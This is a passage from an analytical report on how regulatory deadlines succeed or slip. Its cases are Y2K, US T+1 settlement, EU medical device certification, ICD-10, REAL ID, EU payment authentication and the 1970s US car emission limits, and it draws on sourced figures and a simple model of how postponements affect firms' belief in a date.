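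Agencies also made backup plans in case systems failed. After the new year, a program that tracked nuclear material at the Oak Ridge site began using four-digit years in its file names, but the software that transferred the files was still set up for two-digit years. Staff followed the backup plan and moved the data on magnetic tape until they fixed the fault.

### What still failed

Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, the Department of Defense could no longer process information from one of its intelligence satellite systems, and full service did not return until 3 January. Thomas attributes this to a faulty repair. Systems that warn of sudden wind changes failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have affected flights in bad weather. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and other providers who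 had not updated their software.

In one of the most serious failures that Thomas describes, a computer system in nine British hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, after ten years of correct results. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. No one discovered the fault until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition.

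The full number of Y2K failures is unknown because organisations had little reason to publicise problems they had fixed. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, notes that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Canada, reported no incidents to the international body that collected them, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

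### Countries that spent little

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) sets out the sceptics' objection that countries which spent little also had few failures. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had argued in the press before 2000 that the danger was exaggerated. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, yet the country had no serious trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted and that, except for a few critical systems, organisations should have waited for systems to fail before repairing them. He calls this policy "fix on failure".

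Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in time. Gartner, a research company that advised firms on the problem, expected 35 per cent of failures to occur during 1999, as programs began to handle later dates, and most of the rest during 2000. No critical system had publicly failed in 1999, so the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But many of the most important systems had already been repaired by then, so their good record in 1999 didn't show what would have happened without repairs.

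Italy is also a weaker example than it first appears. In 1999 it spent about $97 per telephone line on year 2000 work, half the $195 spent in the United States but well above the $38 spent in Venezuela, according to figures that Thomas quotes. Telephone lines are a crude substitute for the number of computer systems. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) reports that the Italian and Spanish governments did less in public than the American and British ones, but that neither they nor their countries' large companies ignored the problem.

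Bulgaria is a better example for the sceptics. The spending index of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with United Nations backing to help countries share information, ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center points out that low spenders depended less on computers and that late starters could use cheaper repair tools. The Senate committee adds that many countries set their computers' clocks back, which hid the problem without solving it, or had staff ready to run services by hand.

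Quiggin answers that if late starters could use others' work, Australia should have started late too. This might have suited Australia, but it would not have worked if everyone had done it, because somebody had to test the equipment and develop the tools. The Cooperation Center says that the early starters were those who depended most on technology and could not risk waiting.

Some of the best evidence for the sceptics dates from before the new year. Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reported on 11 December 1999 that none of the faults Cambridge University had found in its roughly 150 departments, institutes and colleges would have seriously harmed its operations, even if staff had ignored them until January. Most of the affected machines only needed their date reset by hand. However, suppliers had already sent software corrections for some large equipment, such as scanners, so Cambridge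 had also benefited from other people's repairs.

People also disagree about whether private companies' spending shows the repairs were worthwhile. Stephen Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee that graded the agencies, argued that companies would not have wasted hundreds of millions of dollars, as Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports. Quiggin replies that managers had good reason to overspend. They risked blame and a lawsuit if they did too little and suffered a failure, but could say the precautions had worked if they did too much.

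The research company IDC estimated that the world had overspent by about $70 billion, according to Computerworld. That is a little over a fifth of IDC's $320 billion estimate of total spending. Both figures are rough, but the evidence fits a mix of waste and real need better than it fits all of the spending being wasted or all of it being needed. Fixing things after they fail is sensible for a bus ticket machine that prints the wrong date, but dangerous for hospital software that goes on giving plausible but wrong results for months.

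### Settling trades a day sooner

When an investor buys a share, the money and the share change hands some time after the trade, in a step called settlement. In the United States, settlement took two business days until 28 May 2024, when the market moved to one business day, known as T+1. This was a switch date, because buyer and seller have to settle on the same day.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, adopted the rule on 15 February 2023, giving firms a little over 15 months. By then the industry had been working on the change for two years, as DTCC's *T+1 After Action Report* (2024) describes. DTCC, an industry-owned company that handles the settlement of US securities trades, led the preparations with the trade bodies for securities firms and investment funds. It published a first proposal in February 2021, and all three issued a joint paper that December.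 More than 100 participants joined working sessions on what would have to change, and in August 2022 the three bodies published a guide with steps and timelines for each part of the business.

The SEC's rule also required brokers to ensure that the parties confirmed their trades as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the day they were made, rather than the next day as before. Firms tested their systems end to end, and groups of them worked through hypothetical computer outages to see what would happen with one day less to recover. During the week of the change, a command centre connected firms that had problems with people who could solve them. Its telephone line stayed open for more than 48 hours because trades from Friday 24 May and Tuesday 28 May were due to settle on the same day, Wednesday 29 May.

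DTCC published the share of trades that firms confirmed by 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. The table's figures for March and April come from a DTCC (2024) announcement two weeks before the change, and those for January and 29 May come from another DTCC (2024) announcement two days after it. The July figures come from the later review. Prime brokers serve hedge funds and other large investors, and custodians hold securities on investors' behalf.

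| Date | All trades | Prime brokers | Fund managers with automatic matching | Custodians, or managers confirming trades themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2024 | 73% | 81% | 92% | 51% |
| March 2024 | 74.95% | 83% | 91% | 55% |
| April 2024 | 83.5% | 92% | 93% | 62% |
| 29 May 2024 | 94.55% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 84.29% |
| End of July 2024 | nearly 95% | 98% | 96% | 88% |

A low rate of confirmation could have led to more failed trades, in which one side does not deliver on time. On 29 May the failure rate was 1.90 per cent in DTCC's main netting system, which combines each firm's purchases and sales before settling them, and 2.92 per cent for other trades. The averages for May under the old timetable had been 2.01 and 3.24 per cent. By July the rates were 2.12 and 3.31 per cent, slightly higher but close to their usual level. The fund to which firms must contribute in case a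 trading partner collapses before settlement shrank from an average of $12.8 billion to $9.8 billion.

The review came from the bodies that had led the project, so they had reason to praise it. The failure rates are harder to dispute, and they show that firms confirmed trades faster without more failed deliveries.

### Judging readiness months ahead

Between January and March, the share of trades that firms confirmed on time rose by about one percentage point a month, to about 75 per cent. A forecast based on that trend would have been about 77 per cent for the end of May, but the actual share was 94.55 per cent.

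The main reason is probably that the figure measured what firms did, which could differ from what they were able to do. Before 28 May, a fully prepared firm lost little by confirming its trades the next morning. Changing staff hours or switching on a new system made sense only near the date. Part of the rise also came from new preparation, since 59 more fund managers joined DTCC's automatic matching service in April alone.

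Outside observers made a similar mistake about the year 2000. According to Quiggin, a British business group advised travellers on 8 November 1999 to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The Senate committee later thought forecasters might have underestimated how many repairs countries would make in the last two months of 1999. The Cooperation Center found that public reports were usually weeks or even months out of date, and that the people doing the work had less time to write them as the deadline approached.

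The Center also found that national coordinators had nearly always predicted the outcome in their own countries better than outsiders had. The Center worked for those coordinators and may have been generous to them. But it plausibly explained their accuracy by noting that a coordinator who promised too much would have had to answer for it in January.

A low readiness figure months ahead therefore doesn't show that an industry will miss its date, but officials can't assume that a late surge will come. A few days before ARPANET blocked its old protocol, fewer than a third of the internet's hosts accepted remote logins over the new one, and many American households bought a converter box only after they had lost their television picture. Latecomers like these can at least catch up in days or weeks.

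It is more useful to ask what the unready firms still have to do, how long it takes and whose help they need. The late surge in confirmed trades was possible because DTCC already had a matching service that could take on more firms, and a fund manager can join such a service within weeks. If each firm had needed a nine-month inspection, a rate of 75 per cent in March would have been a serious warning.

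### Medical devices without enough assessors

In April 2017 the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation, partly in response to a scandal over a French company that had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. The regulation required better clinical evidence and closer checks. As under the old directives, makers of all but the simplest devices need a certificate from a notified body. The regulation extended this requirement to some products that makers had been able to assess themselves, including much medical software.

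The law also made every notified body apply for designation again, under stricter rules. Applications could not begin until November 2017, and the first designation came in January 2019. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, there were 20 designated bodies, compared with more than 50 working under the old directives in 2017. Demand for assessments had grown over the same period.

EU legislators changed the timetable twice:

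| Decision | Date when the regulation applies | Last date for devices with certificates under the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2024 |
| April 2020 | 26 May 2021 | 26 May 2024 |
| March 2023 | 26 May 2021 | 31 December 2027 for higher-risk devices, 31 December 2028 for others |

The first delay was a response to the pandemic, and the second was mainly a response to the backlog in certification. When the European Commission proposed the second delay in January 2023, there were 36 notified bodies. The Commission's figures from October 2022 showed 22,793 valid certificates under the old directives, of which 21,406 were due to expire between the start of 2023 and May 2024. Manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for new certificates, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990. The bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024 if nothing changed.

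That forecast implies about 264 new certificates a month. If every old certificate needed replacing, nearly 15,800 would still have been missing in May 2024, and issuing them at the same rate would have taken another five years. This overstates the backlog, because some makers were going to withdraw old products or combine several on one certificate. Even so, makers could not have met the date by working harder in the last few months. Without an extension, hospitals might have lost devices already in use that had no known fault.

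The makers were partly responsible, since they had filed far fewer applications than there were old certificates. Some had put off applying and others had struggled to find a notified body with time for them, but the totals do not separate the two groups. Notified bodies had also issued certificates for only about a quarter of the applications they had received, so many makers that had applied were still waiting.

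By 2025 there were about 50 notified bodies for the regulation. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader revision of the law that would, among other things, end the five-year limit on certificates.

### Firms' own work and the services they share

A firm can often speed up its own work as a date approaches by hiring staff, paying overtime or postponing other projects. A notified body can't grow that quickly, because it needs trained experts and government approval. It also serves many firms, so its delays hold up all of them. In Sweden, other work similarly depended on the compensation rules for bus companies, which came first in the longest chain of jobs.

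A shared service can be an information exchange as well as a physical facility, and trade groups as well as official bodies can run one. Before 2000, American companies had valuable information about which products would fail, but hesitated to share it for fear of being sued or accused of breaking competition law. In October 1998 Congress limited their liability for statements made in good faith. Trade groups could then compare test results, and electricity companies held regional conferences on faults in their equipment. The Food and Drug Administration helped run a public database on medical equipment, which received about 317,000 inquiries in under 18 months. In Britain, Anderson recalls, the Medical Devices Agency refused to set up a general exchange of this kind because it could not verify the information, so each hospital had to find out for itself.

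The settlement project is a good example of finding shared obstacles early. Foreign investors often need dollars to pay for American shares, and many buy them through CLS, a currency service that had an early evening deadline. The working groups asked whether CLS could change its deadline and learned that it could not before May 2024, so investors and their custodians adapted their own procedures. CLS's trading volumes stayed normal. DTCC also published its end-of-day prices for exchange-traded funds earlier, because same-day transactions in those funds depended on them.

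Officials who set a deadline for firms therefore need an earlier one for the shared services and standards they depend on. For medical devices, officials could have estimated how many certificates each notified body could issue per month, compared this with the number due to expire, and started designating bodies well before the deadline began to affect firms. They could do the same calculation for AI companies that need a notified body or a harmonised standard.

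The 2023 extension set separate deadlines for work that makers could largely do themselves and for certification, which depended on the notified bodies' capacity. To use the extra time, a maker had to have applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and have a quality management system that met the new rules by the same date. It also had to sign an agreement with a notified body by 26 September 2024, which required finding one willing to sign. The certificate could come as late as 2027 or 2028.

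## Postponement and enforcement: whether people believe the date

Unlike the 2023 extension for medical devices, most postponements give the same extra time to firms that prepared and firms that did nothing. Both groups will remember the postponement when officials announce the next date.

### When it pays to prepare

Suppose a firm must spend €2 million to prepare for a rule, and will lose €5 million in fines and missed sales if the rule applies while it is unprepared. In the simplest model, the firm prepares if the cost is less than the loss multiplied by the chance that the date holds. If the firm puts that chance at 60 per cent, its expected loss from not preparing is €3 million, so it prepares. If it puts the chance below 40 per cent, it waits.

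A postponement makes firms give the next date a lower chance of being kept, because they learn from it what kind of government they are dealing with. Suppose they think it equally likely that theirs is strict, and keeps 90 per cent of its dates, or lenient, and keeps 30 per cent. They then give the first date a 60 per cent chance of being kept. A strict government postpones 10 per cent of the time and a lenient one 70 per cent, so after a postponement firms see only a 12.5 per cent chance that theirs is strict. The chance they give the new date falls to 37.5 per cent. Our firm's expected loss from doing nothing falls to just under €1.9 million, and it stops preparing.

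If many firms face the same €2 million cost of preparing, but their losses from being unprepared are spread evenly between zero and €10 million, about 67 per cent of them prepare for the first date and 47 per cent for the second. If the government postpones again, 36 per cent prepare for the third. Governments often postpone because too few firms are ready, so each fall in preparation makes another postponement more likely.

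This exaggerates the damage, because the model treats a postponed cost as one the firm never pays, when usually the firm pays it later. If the date moves by two years and the interest rate is 5 per cent, putting off a €2 million expense saves about €190,000. A firm that prepared on time might also have to spend €400,000 to keep its work current until the new date. Waiting would then save about €590,000 if the date moves, and nothing if it holds. With these figures, 96 per cent of the firms prepare for the first date and 90 per cent for the second. So a postponement does far more harm when firms conclude that the rule may never apply than when they expect it to come later.

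The loss from being unprepared can change too, since a grace period makes the rule cheaper to ignore for a while. Three rules that missed their first dates show how people react to each kind of leniency:

| Rule | First date | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US diagnosis codes (ICD-10) | 1 October 2013 | Moved to 1 October 2014, then to 1 October 2015 |
| US identity cards for air travel (REAL ID) | May 2008 | Moved repeatedly, finally to 7 May 2025, with full enforcement by 5 May 2027 |
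| EU identity checks for online card payments | 14 September 2019 | Legal date kept, but authorities could withhold enforcement until 31 December 2020 |
| The same checks in the United Kingdom | 14 September 2019 | Legal date kept, but enforcement put off to March 2021, then September 2021, then March 2022 |

### Diagnosis codes: moving the date twice

American hospitals and doctors put a code for each diagnosis on the claims they send to insurers, who use the codes to decide what to pay. Until 2015 the codes came from the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which had about 14,000 diagnosis codes. The American version of the tenth revision, ICD-10, has nearly 70,000. In January 2009 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ordered the whole industry to change to ICD-10 on 1 October 2013. This was a switch date, since an insurer can't process a claim unless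 its system uses the same codes as the hospital's.

The industry had more than four and a half years' notice. But by early 2012 a separate change to the format of electronic claims had gone badly, doctors were complaining about the number of new rules, and surveys showed that many organisations weren't ready. HHS moved the date to 1 October 2014. Medicare officials were adamant that this date would hold, according to HealthLeaders' *CMS Confirms ICD-10 Deadline* (2014), but Congress overruled them. AJMC's *HHS Final Rule Sets ICD-10 Switch for Oct. 1, 2015* traces the second delay to a single sentence in an annual bill on Medicare's payments to doctors. The bill became law on 1 April 2014, six months before the switch was due, and prohibited HHS from requiring the new codes before October 2015.

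Some organisations thought they could now use either set of codes, and others expected a delay of more than a year. HHS took four months to settle the matter with a new rule, *Administrative Simplification* (2014), in which it chose the shortest delay the law allowed. HHS estimated that the extra year would cost between $1.16 billion and $6.85 billion, with a middle figure of $4 billion. Hospitals and large medical practices would bear a little over half of that, and commercial insurers most of the rest.

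These totals are rough. HHS assumed, as it had for the first delay, that an extra year would add 10 to 30 per cent to what organisations had already spent or budgeted. It had more direct knowledge of Medicare's own costs. In 2012 HHS expected a year's delay to cost Medicare $5 million to $10 million. By 2014 Medicare had almost finished preparing, and the estimate for a year's delay was three to four times as high, at $21 million to $32 million, because officials announced the delay later.

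The organisations that had believed the date lost the most. Insurers had programmed their systems to accept the new codes from October 2014 and had to reprogram them to take the old ones for another year. Hospitals had to renegotiate contracts, keep project staff on and test everything again in the following year's systems. Many had begun training their staff and had to decide whether to continue. None could use the new codes early, because the rule required everyone to keep using the old ones until 30 September 2015.

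HHS wrote that organisations representing a "significant majority" of the industry had reported being prepared for October 2014. But in a survey that June of 5,000 members of a professional body for medical coders, only 13 per cent were prepared for that date. The large organisations were probably ready and many small ones weren't, so the delay gave unprepared organisations relief but cost prepared ones money. HHS did not estimate the delay's cost to small practices, and it expected the extra time to help them more than it hurt them.

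WEDI, an industry body for electronic health data, surveyed organisations before and after the second delay. Two thirds of the doctors and hospitals that answered in August 2014 had slowed their preparations or put them on hold, according to Health Data Management's *Survey Shows Providers Making Little ICD-10 Progress*. By February 2015 only 25 per cent had begun exchanging test claims with outside partners, down from about 35 per cent in August, as reported in HealthExec's *Latest WEDI ICD-10 readiness survey shows delay didn't help*. Uncertainty about further delays appeared as an obstacle in more than half of the responses, according to Healthcare Innovation.

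The fall from 35 to 25 per cent probably doesn't mean that organisations undid their testing. The August survey covered 324 doctors and hospitals and the February one covered 796, so the second group may have included a larger share that were behind. Gruber, writing for Health IT Answers, repeated WEDI's warning that its respondents were not a proper sample and were probably better prepared than the industry as a whole. More respondents named competing internal priorities as an obstacle (three fifths, as AJMC reported) than doubt about the date. The two obstacles are hard to separate, though, since a manager with several projects will sensibly put off the one whose deadline might move.

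WEDI's president warned that there would be significant disruption in October 2015 unless everyone made a dedicated effort. The date held, and the switch to ICD-10 went smoothly, at least for Medicare. By its own figures for 1 to 27 October, Medicare denied 10.1 per cent of claims, against a usual 10 per cent, and rejected only 0.09 per cent because of an invalid ICD-10 code. It had made the change easier by promising in July that, for a year, its reviewers would not refuse doctors' claims merely because a code was too general, provided that it came from the right family of codes. This grace period did not cover the switch itself, and claims with the old codes still failed.

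### REAL ID: twenty years of deadlines

In 2005 Congress passed the REAL ID Act, which set minimum security standards for the driving licences and identity cards that American states issue. People would need a card that met the standards to board a domestic flight or enter many federal buildings, unless they had another accepted document such as a passport. This requirement was due to take effect after three years. The Department of Homeland Security's 2008 regulations gave travellers until December 2014 or December 2017, depending on their age. The department later postponed the deadline to October 2020, then to October 2021, May 2023 and finally 7 May 2025, citing the pandemic for the last three changes.

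By January 2024, almost nineteen years after the law, only 56 per cent of state cards met the standard. The number was growing by 0.56 per cent a month, and at that rate the share would reach about 61 per cent by the deadline. In 22 states the share was below 40 per cent. These figures come from TSA (2025), a rule published by the Transportation Security Administration, the part of the department that screens air passengers. TSA (2025) attributes much of the delay to the earlier extensions, because people had learned to expect another and felt no urgency. The department had usually announced an extension several months before the deadline, so the last-minute rush that deadlines tend to produce never began.

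The department inferred this from slow adoption, which has other explanations. Americans renew their licences only every few years, and many could wait until their next renewal to get the card. Those who never fly had little reason to get it. But the slow growth suggests that another extension would not have helped much.

TSA therefore kept the date but relaxed enforcement. Federal agencies could phase in enforcement over up to two years, provided they published their plans and enforced the rule fully by 5 May 2027. They could give warnings or let each person use an old card a limited number of times. Counting those uses would have meant collecting names and licence numbers, so the department expected most agencies to prefer warnings.

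It considered grace periods of one to five years. Many people fly only once or twice a year, so a traveller might receive a first warning at the end of a one-year period and have no time to get a card. It thought that a period of more than two years would weaken the reason to hurry. This is a useful way to choose a grace period's length, because a warning works only if people get it while they can still act on it.

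On 7 May 2025 most airports ran smoothly. Travellers without an accepted document received a flyer saying they would need one for their next flight, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Most airports are operating smoothly on the first day* (2025). Officials sent some of them to a separate line for extra checks. The Hill's *TSA* quotes a spokesperson who called this "full enforcement", although passengers without an accepted document could still fly. Von Quednow reported for CNN that many people had scrambled for appointments at licensing offices in the weeks before.

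About 81 per cent of passengers had an accepted document on that first day. By December the figure was 94 per cent, according to Michigan Public's *U.S. air travelers without REAL IDs will be charged a $45 fee* (2025). That rise took less than seven months, during which the only consequences for passengers without one were a warning and some extra screening. Neither figure is comparable with the 56 per cent of cards from January 2024, because both count passengers instead of cards, and many passengers showed a passport. Some of the rise may also have come from people who learned to bring a passport and still have an old licence.

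The penalty then rose on 1 February 2026, when TSA began charging travellers without an accepted document $45 for an alternative identity check (TSA, *$45 Fee Option for Air Travelers Without a REAL ID*, 2026). The fee still applied in mid-November (Money Talks News, *Flying for the Holidays Without a REAL ID Costs $45*, 2026).

Staged enforcement also gave state offices time to catch up. Newsroom America's *REAL ID Wait Times in New Jersey Fall From 73 Days* (2026) reports that the average wait for an appointment in New Jersey fell from 73 days at the start of 2026 to three days by November. The state had begun accepting electronic bank statements and bills as proof of address, which halved failed visits, and seven more offices had started issuing the cards. If officials had turned people away from flights in May 2025, some would have missed trips because they couldn't get an appointment.

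### Online payments: a rule without penalties

Strong customer authentication is the EU's name for checking a payer's identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code sent to the payer's phone. EU payments law required banks and payment companies to apply it to most online card payments from 14 September 2019. Merchants had to adapt their checkout pages too, because the customer's bank can't ask for a code if the page has no place for the request.

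The detailed rules had been public since at least November 2017, but many merchants had not heard of them. In letters collected in Merchant Risk Council's *MRC Correspondence with European Commission and European Banking Authority on SCA Deadline* (2020), European Commission officials later described a "clear absence of awareness" in 2019 among merchants and others. If banks had begun to refuse payments that September, many customers of unprepared shops could not have paid.

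In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national bank supervisors, told those supervisors that they could temporarily withhold enforcement, though it had no power to change the date in the law. In October it set 31 December 2020 as the end of this grace period and required payment companies to report on their progress. The UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had already agreed an 18-month plan with the industry. The FCA (2019) told firms that it could not change the legal deadline but would not take action against them simply for missing it, provided they took the steps in the plan.

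The pandemic began a few months later. Merchants asked for six more months in April, May and June 2020, pointing to the UK, which had just moved its own enforcement date to September 2021. The Commission refused in June and again in July. The merchants' group had written that its members were ready and that the fault lay with the banks, payment companies or card networks. The Commission replied that it was "a bit disturbing" to hear this from everyone involved. In December the group asked for enforcement in stages and warned of a catastrophe in January, when shoppers in lockdown might be unable to buy groceries. The EBA kept the deadline at the end of December.

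Payment companies had to file reports that show what happened around that date. The figures below come from the EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* (2021). The first three rows are medians across countries, and the last is an average.

| | June 2020 | September 2020 | December 2020 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchants able to support the checks | 70% | 74% | 91% | 96% |
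| Cards set up for the checks | 62% | 64% | 91% | 98% |
| Online card payments that broke the rule, as reported by customers' banks | 73% | 63% | 60% | 11% |
| Fraud as a share of the value of payments, as reported by customers' banks | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

Merchants and banks got ready before the grace period ended, mostly in its last three months, but the share of payments that broke the rule hardly changed until penalties applied. In December 2020, nine in ten merchants could support the checks, yet 60 per cent of payments in the median country still broke the rule. Four months later, the median was 11 per cent. American securities firms behaved the same way before the change to faster settlement in 2024.

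Much of the improvement came from applying exemptions rather than checking more customers. The law exempts some payments, such as small ones and those that a bank's analysis rates as low-risk, but the bank or payment company has to apply the exemption. The share of payments that customers' banks exempted rose from an average of 12 per cent in late 2020 to 35 per cent in April 2021. The median share for which a bank asked for the checks rose by only 12 percentage points, from 16 to 28 per cent. Many firms therefore complied by sorting their payments properly, as the law intended, but this was a smaller change than the table suggests.

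Fraud fell by about half from June 2020, but the EBA says only that the checks may have caused this. Some of the fall came before enforcement began, and the figures may be slightly too low because banks discover some fraud later.

Enforcement disrupted payments. The consultancy CMSPI estimated that a quarter of transactions in Europe failed in June 2021, according to The Paypers. Among payments that went through the newer version of the checking system, the failure rate was 38 per cent in Belgium and 33 per cent in Germany. Not all of these were lost sales, since customers could try again or use another card, and some failures will have stopped fraudsters. Still, the merchants had been right that the system would work badly at first.

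In the UK, the FCA moved its enforcement date to September 2021 because of the pandemic, then to 14 March 2022, citing "ongoing challenges" (*Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*). UK firms had two and a half years between the legal date and the date when they risked a penalty, twice as long as the EBA allowed in the EU.

### Which kind of leniency people still believe

When a date arrives too soon, a government can move it, keep it with a grace period, or keep it but enforce it only in some places. In the model, moving the date makes people think the next one is less likely to hold, while a grace period reduces the loss from being unprepared. Uneven enforcement penalizes one firm for a breach that another commits without penalty.

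The ICD-10 transition provides fairly direct evidence that moving a date weakens belief in it. In WEDI's February 2015 survey, with eight months left and the date confirmed by regulation, more than half of the responses still mentioned doubt about whether there would be further delays. The fact that two thirds of doctors and hospitals slowed down in 2014 is poor evidence, since an organisation that fully believed in the October 2015 date might also have slowed down when it gained a year.

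But belief can recover after a postponement. The ICD-10 switch went well on its third date, and the American television switchover took place in June 2009 after one short postponement. Both new dates were near and definite, and the government kept them. REAL ID was postponed more often, over a much longer time and sometimes by years, so many people had reason to wonder if the rule would ever apply. The model predicts the most damage in that situation.

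A grace period lets people who prepared on time benefit from their preparation. A shop that had installed the new payment checks by September 2019 could use them at once, and a traveller with a REAL ID avoided the extra screening in May 2025. By contrast, when ICD-10 was postponed in 2014, a hospital that was ready had to wait another year to use the new codes. Whether a grace period is practical depends partly on the kind of date. Airports can accept both old and new identity cards, so officials can be lenient with one traveller without affecting the next. For a switch date, allowing both practices may be expensive, as it would have been for insurers processing two sets of codes, or dangerous, as it would have been on Swedish roads. Officials can sometimes relax the details of a switch while everyone still makes it on the same day, as Medicare did when it was lenient about the precision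 of codes for a year.

The payment figures are the best evidence that people can believe in the end of a grace period. The share of merchants able to support the checks rose from 74 to 91 per cent between September and December 2020, after the Commission had twice refused a delay. But nobody asked the merchants what they believed, and some of the rise would have come anyway, because people tend to finish work just before a deadline. The growth of online shopping in the pandemic also gave merchants a reason to improve their payment systems. We can't compare this with the UK, where the end of the grace period moved twice, because there are no matching figures.

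A grace period whose end keeps moving is hard to distinguish from a series of postponements. Firms deciding whether to prepare in 2021 cared about when they might be punished, so it made little difference to them that the FCA had never changed the legal date. Officials can make the end of a grace period more believable by writing it into the rule, as TSA did with 5 May 2027. They can also raise the penalty in steps before then, or give leniency only to firms that follow an agreed plan, as the FCA did.

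Uneven enforcement is the least attractive approach. A Commission official wrote in 2020 that the EBA's leniency, though justified, had created an "uncertain and uneven legal environment", because each country's supervisor decided how to use it. Banco de España's *The implementation of strong authentication in card-based e-commerce* describes how some supervisors considered phasing in the checks even after the grace period ended, starting with large payments. Merchants had already used the UK's extension to argue for one in the EU, so one regulator's leniency reduced confidence in another's date. Uneven enforcement also hurts firms that comply, because a shop that asks customers for a code will lose some of them to a shop that doesn't. Both shops therefore have a reason to skip the check, like the two firms that would each rather skip a safety measure.

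National supervisors will rarely be equally ready, so some unevenness is unavoidable in a law they enforce. They can limit it by agreeing on one final date and by phasing in the rule by payment size or type of firm instead of by country. A shop then at least faces the same rule as its competitors.

These cases don't show that a grace period is always better than moving the date. Postponement can be the right choice when nobody can comply, because leaving a rule unenforced while everyone breaks it teaches people that the authorities don't mean it. EU legislators gave a similar reason for moving the AI Act's dates in 2026. But a late postponement costs more than an early one for firms that prepared.

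REAL ID will be the hardest test of whether a grace period can make people believe a deadline again after repeated postponements. The final date, 5 May 2027, is five months away. Until then, a traveller without the right document pays $45 and loses some time, but does not miss the flight. Someone who flies once a year may reasonably decide that this is less trouble than collecting the papers and visiting a licensing office.

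## Deadlines for methods that do not yet exist

In the transitions described so far, people could find out what to do. Swedish coachbuilders knew how to move a bus door, and an American household that lost its picture in 2009 could buy a converter box. The uncertainty was whether they would do it in time. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because some AI safety duties require results that no known method reliably produces.

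A technology-forcing deadline sets a date for meeting a requirement that no available technology yet meets. The closest precedent is the US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required cuts in exhaust pollution that no car on sale could achieve. Carmakers eventually achieved most of those cuts.

### Ninety per cent by 1975

American regulators had previously waited for someone to invent a solution. In the 1950s a lawyer for Los Angeles County advised that the county could not require emission-control devices on new cars until a satisfactory one was on the market, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). Under that rule, a carmaker that perfected a device would only have triggered a requirement to install it. In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls.

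In 1970 Congress wrote both the required emission cuts and their deadlines into law. From the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit 90 per cent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than 1970 models, and from 1976, 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. The chief sponsor, Senator Edmund Muskie, said industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". According to the website Resilience, Ford warned Congress that it could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975 with the technology it had.

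Congress did provide what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if, among other conditions, the companies had tried in good faith and effective technology was still unavailable. The National Academy of Sciences would independently study the companies' progress.

Five manufacturers asked for the extra year in spring 1972. The EPA had data on 500 test cars, and only one had met the limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, according to the D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). No car had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which it had to stay within the limits.

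William Ruckelshaus, who headed the EPA, refused the request on the basis of predicted emissions. His staff multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars they used an average factor of 0.80, which meant the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emitted 0.30 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would therefore emit 0.24 at 50,000 by the EPA's estimate, which was under the limit of 0.41, and 0.75 by the Academy's, which was over it.

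Four of the companies appealed, and in February 1973 the court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider. It held that the EPA had to show its method of prediction was reliable, and that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. In April he granted the one-year delay. His decision, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), summarises the industry's claims. Every manufacturer said the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust gas chemically before it leaves the car, could not yet achieve the full cuts. They also expected repeated production stoppages if all cars needed one in the first year. Chrysler added that a large share of converters would fail in use. Ford and General Motors were less pessimistic and offered to start with California.

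Ruckelshaus set interim limits that he thought most models could meet without a converter. He set stricter limits for California, which had about a tenth of national sales. Those limits would require a converter on every car, so that each company would learn to mass-produce converters before the whole country depended on them.

Carmakers went well beyond what he had required. No new American cars had a catalytic converter in the 1974 model year, and about 81 per cent had one in 1975. Earlier controls had changed how the engine burned fuel, which made cars drive worse and use more petrol. The converter cleaned the gas afterwards, so engineers could probably reverse some of those changes. Chrysler had testified that the 1975 limits would increase fuel consumption, but *Auto Emissions Fact Sheet* (Muskie, 1977) reports that its cars went 12 per cent further on the same amount of fuel that year.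 Lead ruins the converter, and the EPA had ordered oil companies to make unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

The full limits took much longer. Congress postponed them by a year in 1974, and the EPA postponed them again in 1975, to the 1978 model year. A bill to delay them further died in the Senate in 1976. The Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) recounts that by the summer of 1977 the carmakers faced a shutdown, because production of their 1978 models was about to start and the cars could not meet the limits. Managers and the car workers' union lobbied Congress together, and President Carter signed a new timetable on 7 August. The table gives the limits in grams per mile.

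| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Original limits for 1975 and 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, outside California | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
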